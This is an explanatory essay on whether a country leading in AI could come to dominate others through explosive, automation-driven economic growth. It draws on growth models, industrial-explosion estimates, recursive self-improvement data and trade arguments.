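# Could a lead in AI become dominance through economic growth?

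## What does it mean to win by outgrowing everyone else?

On one view, the country leading in AI could come to dominate the others without any single decisive weapon and without having to invade them. AI would make its economy, industry and science grow so much faster than theirs that after some years they could no longer compete. This view borrows from two others. Most people who write about AI and the balance of power treat AI as a weapon, or as a machine for inventing weapons. Others compare it to electricity, which made whole economies more productive as firms learned to use it.

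The view is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. The argument matters even if no such system exists, because governments and companies already plan for the possibility.

### The superweapon and the new electricity

In the superweapon picture, the balance of power shifts when a country gains one particular capability, which it either has or lacks. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organization, gave an example in his US Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. An AGI might become so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could strike first and leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two grades of advantage. A state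 with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue rivals with cyberweapons or advanced drones even though their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also cancel the deterrent, for instance by locating every missile submarine or shooting down every missile.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert writing and calls the broader outlook the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead helps the leader get further ahead. They expect the leader to become able to neutralize its opponents' defenses with few resources.

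Sceptics question both AI's power as a weapon and the value of a lead in it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that an AI with perfect foresight might find the route through prepared defenses with the fewest losses, but that those losses would still be heavy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and that AI has no comparable finish line.

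A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, raises productivity across many industries as it spreads, a process economists call diffusion. Ding (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, argues that these technologies raise productivity only after a long period of diffusion. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every sector of an economy is a potential adopter. The gains then go to the country that adopts most widely, which may not be the inventor. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the IMF, contrasts this with an older theory that nations rise by dominating a few new industries.

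In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) also argue that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often mattered more to the balance of power than particular weapons. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that let sailors fix their longitude. It also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Pruet and colleagues stress that adoption can be slow, too. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary they interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast who cannot open his jaw. Factory owners at first used electricity only to replace a central engine, and Pruet and colleagues suspect that AI's users may be at a similar stage.

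In the growth view, AI creates an advantage as electricity did, through use in laboratories, factories and offices all at once, and the result resembles that of a superweapon, a lead so large that nobody can contest it. But general-purpose technologies have tended to cross borders, and in Ding's account they reorder the great powers without leaving one of them alone at the top. A superweapon is decisive in large part because it comes as a surprise, and a surge in a country's output is hard to hide. Because AI would also make rivals richer if it spread abroad, the growth view depends on AI spreading quickly within the leading country and slowly elsewhere.

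Some of the writers discussed above mention economic growth alongside weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues put a passage on economic power next to their list of superweapons. They argue that capable AI running on chips turns capital into labor, so a nation's strength may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has. Mitre told the senators about "systemic shifts" in the instruments of national power directly after "wonder weapons". Amadori and colleagues include an explosion in production capacity, along with bioweapons and drone swarms, in their list of capabilities that could bring decisive advantage. These writers treat growth as one item among several, while Tom Davidson treats it as a separate route to dominance in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

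### How growth compounds

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and economists adjust it for inflation to measure growth. It is a blunt measure because it counts a billion dollars of haircuts the same as a billion dollars of missiles.

An economy growing at a steady rate doubles in a fixed time. The rule of 70 estimates this time as 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. At 3 percent a year, about the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in roughly 23 years. At 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it doubles in about 2.6 years, slightly longer than the rule gives because the rule is less accurate at high rates. If two countries each produce 100 units today and one grows at 3 percent while the other grows at 30, then after ten years the first produces about 134 units and the second about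 1,380.

That tenfold gap opened because the growth rates differed. When two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. If they produce 200 and 100 units and both grow at 3 percent a year, they produce about 400 and 200 after 23 years. The gap in units doubles, but the larger country is still twice the size of the smaller one. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and Davidson notes that countries have grown roughly this way in recent history, with output doubling about every 30 years.

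Superexponential growth is different because the rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson illustrates it with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Under this equation an economy's growth rate at any moment equals k times its current output, which means that bigger economies grow faster. Suppose k is such that an economy of 100 grows at 3 percent and an economy of 200 at 6 percent:

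| Years elapsed | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6% | 100 | 2 |
| 8.3 | 400 | 12% | 133 | 3 |
| 12.5 | 800 | 24% | 160 | 5 |
| 14.6 | 1,600 | 48% | 178 | 9 |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always 16.7 years behind. Under exponential growth, that constant delay would keep the ratio between their outputs constant, but here the ratio keeps growing, and the growth view depends on this result. The equation cannot hold forever, since after 16.7 years it gives the larger economy infinite output. At best it describes a phase that ends when growth runs into limits on energy, materials or technology. The table also leaves out trade and copying between the two countries, and Davidson regards copying as the most serious objection to his argument.

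AGI might produce growth like this by letting countries invest in more labor. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot quickly add workers. If AI does the work, the country can invest its output in chips and robots, which add labor and so produce more output. Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

Some of that disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it modestly, as roughly human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Davidson also includes the automation of physical labor. An economy with unlimited programmers but no additional welders would soon run short of welding, so the modest definition supports a much weaker case for growth.

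### What "decisive" means

The standard term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 definition, an actor has one when its "technological and other advantages" are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this ability and never use it. The advantage also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The same entry adds that domination may require safety from attack as well as the power to destroy, so a country that could ruin its rivals but not survive their retaliation might not qualify.

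Early discussion of the idea assumed a sudden leap by one AI project. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual progress could also lead to dominance. He assumed, following a slogan he credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He thought a power 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it during or after the Industrial Revolution, noting that steam-driven ironclads made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead would shrink to between 0.3 and 3 years, and technology projects often have leads that long. A leading project could also pull further ahead by keeping its own discoveries private while using everyone else's public ones. He estimated at least a 30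 percent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

He later withdrew the central step, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. Suppose researchers everywhere make 30 discoveries a year and the leading project has 90 that nobody else has, a three-year lead. If the pace rises to 300 a year, those 90 discoveries amount to a lead of less than four months, and the project needs 900 to stay three years ahead. If every project kept everything secret, the leader's own faster progress would produce the extra discoveries. But if most of its ideas come from public research, which speeds up its rivals equally, its lead in time shrinks.

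Kokotajlo still held that the necessary lead shrinks as progress accelerates, and that leads of that length are common. His correction matters mainly for actors with a small share of world research, so it weakens the case for a company more than the case for a country. Christiano, whose view Kokotajlo had set out to challenge, told him it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power" to pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

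Davidson starts from Bostrom's definition and asks whether a country could meet it through economic growth, "without acting aggressively towards other countries". He tentatively concludes that a leading country, or more easily a bloc of allies, probably could if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from leaking.

Bostrom's term describes a position that an actor has or lacks. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, defines something closer to a trend. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback among AI capability, its use across the economy and investment keeps widening an initial lead, until nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance in time. The gap may still be small when this begins, so a follower could be in serious trouble while output figures are nearly level. A leader with an enormous margin might have no such advantage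 if the margin were closing. Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage a capacity for dominance and distinguishes it from the political intent to use it.

### Rich, advanced and strong

Economic superiority means producing more than others. Technological superiority means making things that others cannot make, and military superiority means being able to beat others in a fight and withstand their retaliation. A country with one of these often has the others, but not always. According to Kokotajlo, small, technologically advanced nations have regularly beaten sprawling empires. A rich country may also keep a small army or buy its weapons abroad.

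CNAS accordingly treats faster growth and new military capabilities as separate ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It says building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply the technology to specific valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and CNAS thinks this might sometimes fail. The growth view begins with economic superiority and has to explain how that leads to the other two kinds before it can reach dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes that outcome as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy, brought about by one state's decisive advantage.

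### The argument in four links

Laid out in order, the growth view makes four claims:

1. AI makes the leader's economy grow explosively, far faster than any economy has grown for long.
2. The lead persists or widens, because rivals cannot copy, buy or steal their way level in time.
3. The leader can turn its wealth into power over other countries, including countries with nuclear weapons.
4. Rivals who see this coming cannot stop it, or choose not to.

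The existing work covers these unevenly. Davidson focuses on the second and sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Sytsma also focuses on the second, using a model of two economic blocs, but he tests what the lagging bloc could achieve with economic countermeasures. CNAS examines conversion into power most closely. Hendrycks and colleagues address intervention most directly. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers.

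The argument holds only if all four claims are true, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. If each claim had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the whole argument would have a 24 percent chance. But the claims are not independent. Faster growth leaves rivals less time to respond, which makes the fourth claim more likely, but it also gives them a stronger reason to act early. An embargo on AI exports may protect the lead but reduce the leader's trade and drive away allies.

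Beyond its individual steps, the argument also assumes that the leader stays in control of its own AI. Sytsma says his model leaves out misuse and loss of control. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption is what separates the dominance doctrine from the doctrine that superintelligence would end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

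## Could AI make an economy grow explosively?

In the growth view, the leading country's economy first grows explosively. The argument for explosive growth is that AI would let a country invest in labor as it now invests in machines.

### Labor that a country can build

Suppose a workshop has ten sewing machines and ten tailors. If the owner buys ten more machines, she gains little, because nobody is free to run them. If she could also buy ten more tailors, her output would double, and she could spend the extra income on doubling it again.

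Economists often describe an economy with the equation Y = A·K^β·L^(1−β), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads), L is labor and A is the level of technology. If β is one third, a country that doubles its capital but keeps the same workforce raises output by only 26 percent. The next doubling takes twice as many new machines and again adds 26 percent, while a growing share of the country's savings goes to replacing worn-out machines. Eventually investment alone stops producing growth. But if AI and robots can do the work of people, the country can build labor as well as capital. Doubling both then doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in more chips and robots.

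*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, adds machine workers to a standard growth model. Its equation for output is Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ. M stands for ordinary computers, which help human workers, and K for all other capital, including education. Labor is L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is the labor of machines intelligent enough to take a person's job. While such machines cost more than people, nobody buys them, so U is zero and growth looks normal. Once computers become cheap enough, investors buy machine workers as fast as they can profit from them.

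Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles in 27 months.

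Most of that speed comes from the falling price of computers. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. If computer prices stayed flat, his equation would give growth of only about 4 percent a year, even with machine workers. He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. In that version, lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without end. The model is too sensitive to predict a growth rate, but it does show that a tenfold speedup follows from ordinary economic assumptions once machines can replace people. Hanson had also extrapolated from the history of world growth to estimate when the economy would start doubling every one to two years. His median date, which he gave with large uncertainties, was around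 2025, and it has passed without that shift.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, gives more weight to ideas. A thousand factories can use the same engine design as well as one can. An economy that doubles its machines, workers and researchers can therefore more than double its output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. This is one source of superexponential growth. The review considers nine objections and finds that most are unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

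### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) sketch how one might unfold in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note. They expect it to start after AI has begun to speed up AI research, and to run more slowly than that speed-up. One reason is that data on physical work is expensive to collect, whereas office work leaves behind documents that an AI can learn from. Another is that building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design, whereas a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once.

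Davidson and Hadshar suggest that people would at first go on doing the physical work, with AI directing them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them in real time, and AI would also replan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so AI might double what a typical worker produces. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so bringing the average firm up to their level could triple its output. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these three gains gives 12, which they round to 10.

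This estimate looks too high. The gains may overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they hire the best workers. Davidson and Hadshar accept that AI cannot quickly improve a firm's equipment. Producing ten times as much would also take far more steel, parts and electricity.

The full feedback loop begins when robots can do all physical work, including making robots. A set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set without any single robot copying itself. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double in about a year with today's physical technology.

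One way to estimate how fast an economy could grow with AI is to ask how quickly existing factories could pay for new ones. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of physical capital they held, so if they had put all of that value into new factories, their capital would have doubled in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could take a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and AI managers could make them more productive.

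The other method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and as well as a very good worker, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on makers renting existing factories, and a robot population that doubled every few months would need new ones, built quickly and at great expense. Accounting for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human engineers lowers it to about a year.

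The paper is inconsistent about the initial doubling time, which it gives as "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The record of fast-growing industries supports this longer figure. The world's stock of factory robots last doubled in six years, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years to double when demand was high.

Growth could then speed up, because goods usually get cheaper as producers gain experience. Across the whole economy, costs have halved after about three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The stock of robots would then grow 512-fold in a little over five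 years.

In the last stage, machines would become very small, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest possible doubling time for robots at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. As a check, they extend the cost trends to the number of robots that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. This gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory could double in a second, so trends extended this far are poor evidence. The animals are better evidence, but they show only that such speeds are physically possible, not that anyone can build a general-purpose factory that reaches them. The argument for dominance doesn't depend on this stage, since a few years of annual doubling would already be a huge change.

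### The input-output calculation

The factory estimate leaves out the mines, power plants and builders that manufacturers depend on. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, August 2026) presents an estimate that covers the whole supply chain. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

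Binder combines these tables with a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it can produce all of its own inputs. An economy with a single industry shows the idea. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and energy and needs *b* dollars of equipment and buildings, and a fraction *d* of that equipment wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at the rate

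g = (1 − a)/b − d

With a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and d = 0.08, g is about 0.75 a year and the economy doubles in 11 months. Binder solves the same problem for 402 industries together, finding the mix that grows fastest. That mix is mostly machinery, metals, energy and construction, with few consumer goods. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

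Output in this economy doubles roughly every year. Binder explains the contrast with today's economy by how much each one can usefully reinvest. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tests the result under less favorable conditions:

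| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories running at an emergency pace | about 11 months |
| The same, with construction and delivery delays in each industry | about 12 months |
| Half of all output consumed | 20 months |
| Solar power, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, factories at today's pace | just over two years |

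Robots make so little difference because they cost little compared with the value of their work. Binder prices one at $30,000. A robot that runs day and night, replacing workers who cost $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. Delays matter more, since capital tied up in a half-built factory produces nothing. Even with construction times of up to two years, though, Binder finds a doubling time well under two years. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so poorer ores would slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, and other sources of energy would then be needed.

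All of these figures describe an economy that already consists of automated factories, and the present economy has hardly any. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition as a new, automated sector that starts from nothing. Each year the old economy invests a fraction *s* of its output in the new sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output needs *v* units of capital, this takes

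T = ln(1 + gv/s)/g years

If g = 0.7 and v = 3, for example, the first doubling takes about 5.4 years when the old economy invests 5 percent of its output and about 3.5 years when it invests 20 percent. Quadrupling investment therefore saves less than two years. In Binder's more detailed simulation, the whole economy also takes several years to double for the first time. During those years, investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

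The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting the factory calculation, so their result is not independent of Binder's. Hanson's result comes from the falling price of computers, whereas Binder holds technology fixed.

A reader of the technical series objected that advanced chips, which need rare machines and long lead times, might hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, so builders could make up for long delays by building more capacity. But he admitted that his data might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. The data are dollar averages for 402 industries, which cannot show that all of them depend on a few suppliers of one machine, and a chip shortage in the first years would delay the whole build-up. Binder also conceded that growth could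 be much slower if AI workers need 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

The calculation depends even more on the step from AI that can think to robots that can do physical work. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a machine, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This is a good argument that capable robots are possible, but it is weaker evidence of when they would arrive. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to take longer to automate than office work.

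### Why most economists expect far less

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American GDP by a total of 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists his estimate with several others, including a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. The highest ten-year estimate is 45 percent for the United States, but even that would add less than 4 percentage points to annual growth, which is far short of explosive.

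These studies all assume that AI can replace only part of human labor. The Council cites Hanson's figure of 45 percent a year for full replacement but leaves that case out of its analysis. So Acemoglu and Binder are mostly answering different questions. Binder complains that Acemoglu in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. In his technical series, he also accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, because full automation may never happen. He argues that the dispute is more about technology than economics. That seems correct, but some objections would still apply if full automation became possible.

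One objection is that some tasks will resist automation. If every product needs a little human work, a shortage of people will eventually limit output, however many robots there are. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans must still do one task in 20, he says, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more people. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks, which could be hard if those tasks need rare skills. The reply is still strong for the growth view, because a 20-fold increase is more than four doublings and would put a country far ahead of rivals that stood still.

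A related objection is that GDP growth slows as people spend more of their income on services that machines cannot provide, such as childcare or live music. Suppose manufactured goods are a fifth of spending and grow by 70 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. GDP then grows by about 16 percent, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Binder counts physical output instead and argues that babysitters don't limit the number of factories. For military purposes he is right, since a country can multiply its output of drones without multiplying its output of concerts. A country could therefore have an industrial explosion without explosive growth in its GDP.

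Others question whether there would be enough demand for so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend on what owners and governments wanted. One reader of his series pointed out that an arms race can absorb unlimited spending.

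New technology also spreads slowly. The Council notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments businesses had made in the 1970s and 1980s. Binder answers that AI workers would fit into firms more like skilled recruits than like a new kind of machine, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. He adds that slow adoption would only delay explosive growth. Even so, a delay would matter to a country that hopes to dominate, since a few years could be long enough for a rival to catch up.

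Governments might also ban or restrict automation. Binder doubts that they could stop it everywhere, because an automated economy could start almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would grow rich. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a Forethought podcast episode about his work, he argues that competition makes restrictions hard to maintain. That is plausible for small restrictions, but leaders who fear losing their jobs, or their control over AI, may care about other things more than growth. The 2023 review lists the strength of the regulatory response among the main open questions.

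The last objection is that new ideas keep getting harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that fields from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more researchers to keep progress steady. Binder replies that his calculation doesn't depend on new ideas, because an economy that can build workers can grow by building more of them. This answers the objection to annual doubling, but not to Davidson and Hadshar's later stages, where growth speeds up because technology improves.

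### What the economy showed in 2025 and 2026

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far is spending on AI itself. According to the Council, AI-related investment added to American GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. The Council compares this with the railroad boom, in which investment peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854, and suggests that the figure rules out the lowest forecasts of AI's impact. But a new data center counts toward GDP when a company builds it, even if it never makes anyone more productive, and the Council notes that the 1.3 percent comes before any productivity gains. A building boom could end without producing those gains, so the figure mainly reflects how much investors expect from AI.

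Businesses report few productivity gains from AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and coauthors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. Executives may miss small gains, and their answers about the past cover years when AI was much weaker. Still, their expectations are far closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Binder's.

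None of this contradicts Hanson's model, in which machine workers have little effect until they become cheaper than people, and a very large effect after that. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against fast growth later. It is more useful to look at whether AI is getting closer to replacing workers, which AI companies have measured most closely in their own research departments.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

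Better AI can help researchers find more efficient algorithms, which in turn make AI better. Many people call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It isn't necessary for the kind of industrial explosion Binder describes, but it could bring AI capable of replacing workers much sooner.

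Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one.

- The return to research measures how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1.
- The effect of algorithms on ability measures how much AI improves when its algorithms do. They score ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and put this number at about 6.5. On that scale, a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points.
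- The effect of ability on research measures how much one more point on the index raises research effort. Nobody has measured it well.

The product exceeds one only if the last number is above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point makes research more than about 15 percent more productive. The loop then sustains itself, because 15 percent more research effort yields algorithms about 15 percent better, which add about one more point.

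Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, surveys and experiments had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, and Claude had gained 16 points on the index since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent a point.

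This estimate is an average over the whole period, and the effect is probably growing. If productivity had quadrupled over the last nine points instead of all 16, the loop would already be at the threshold. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

AI companies' own measures of AI's role in their work have risen quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before it released its coding tool (*RSI Is the New AGI*, 2026). Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. An early version of its Mythos model did better 64 percent of the time in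 April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from OpenAI that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced shows the typical researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures show heavy use of AI, but only some of them help show whether research is moving faster. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and spending is a cost of research rather than a result. The decision test is more relevant, although Anthropic ran it on its own models. Independent tests have given mixed results. An experiment METR published in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers. In 2026 METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had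 already made 82 improvements. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The earlier human work had, however, left them only the harder gains.

Several things could stop an acceleration once it began. Researchers may need more computing power for experiments, even with very capable AI assistants. AI may also improve only some parts of AI development. If training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt.

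They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than at work in general. A company's AI could then improve rapidly at writing software but still have little effect on factories, construction and mining. In that case, faster AI research would not by itself start an industrial explosion.

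## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Explosive growth would give the leading country little power over its rivals if they grew just as fast. Davidson argues that the lead could widen, though he calls his essay speculative and its conclusions tentative.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Davidson's main argument uses the equation for superexponential growth, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which an economy's growth rate is always k times its output. Suppose k is 0.1 and two countries that neither trade nor copy each other start with outputs of 1 and 0.8. The first initially grows at 10 percent a year and the second at 8 percent.

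| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 |

The equation can be rewritten as 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt, so the reciprocal of each country's output falls by 0.1 a year. Because the two reciprocals stay 0.25 apart, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is always 1 + 0.25Y, where Y is the leader's current output. This ratio doesn't include k, which affects how soon the gap opens. The size of the gap depends on how far the leader can grow before it runs into limits. To produce 99 percent of the two countries' combined output, the leader would have to grow nearly 400-fold. If both countries instead hit a ceiling at an output of 20, the follower would reach it two and a half years after the leader and the gap would close.

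A simpler formula gives a similar result without assuming that growth speeds up forever. If the follower repeats the leader's path L years later, and output doubles every T years, the leader's output is 2^(L/T) times the follower's.

| Doubling time | Follower six months behind | Follower two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 2 years | 1.19 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 256 |
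| 1 month | 64 | about 17 million |

A country that is two years behind its rival produces 5 percent less if growth continues at the historical pace, but only a quarter as much if output doubles every year, as Binder calculated for an automated economy. Davidson gives a more extreme example, in which a country starts with 50 percent more output than its rival. If both grow at 3 percent, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth then speeds up until output doubles every two years and the leader stays 14 years ahead, its lead amounts to seven doublings, and it produces 128 times as much as its rival.

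The formula can also convert a lead in GDP into years of technological lead. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological advantage. At the historical pace, output doubles roughly every 30 years. This inference works only if the extra output comes from better technology, because a country with twice as many people and the same technology also has twice the GDP.

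The gap depends on L divided by T, and the tables assume that L stays fixed while T shrinks. If rivals learned to copy faster as T shrank, L would shrink too, and the ratio might not change.

### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The equation treats each country as if it used only what it produced itself. Davidson accepts that when countries trade, what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with each other, and everyone got advanced AI at the same time, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then pull away even without trade, and could use the threat of ending trade to insist on deals that preserved its lead.

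A country with a quarter of world output cannot easily raise its share to half through bargaining. Without trade its share would shrink toward zero, so it has little leverage. Davidson notes that the United States has traded for a century without coming to produce most of the world's output.

The threshold of one half applies only if k is the same everywhere. Under the equation, the side with the larger product of k and output grows faster, so the United States could outgrow everyone else from its present size if its k were more than three times theirs. Much better AI might raise its k that much, but only until other countries had similar AI, so the trade objection depends partly on how fast AI spreads.

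Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass half of world output because of its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent, and says that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. He must be multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times America's quarter share would be 200 percent. That ratio is 1 to 3 today, and eight times that is 8 to 3, or about 73 percent of world output. China's ratio is 1 to 4, so the same increase would make it 8 to 4, or two thirds.

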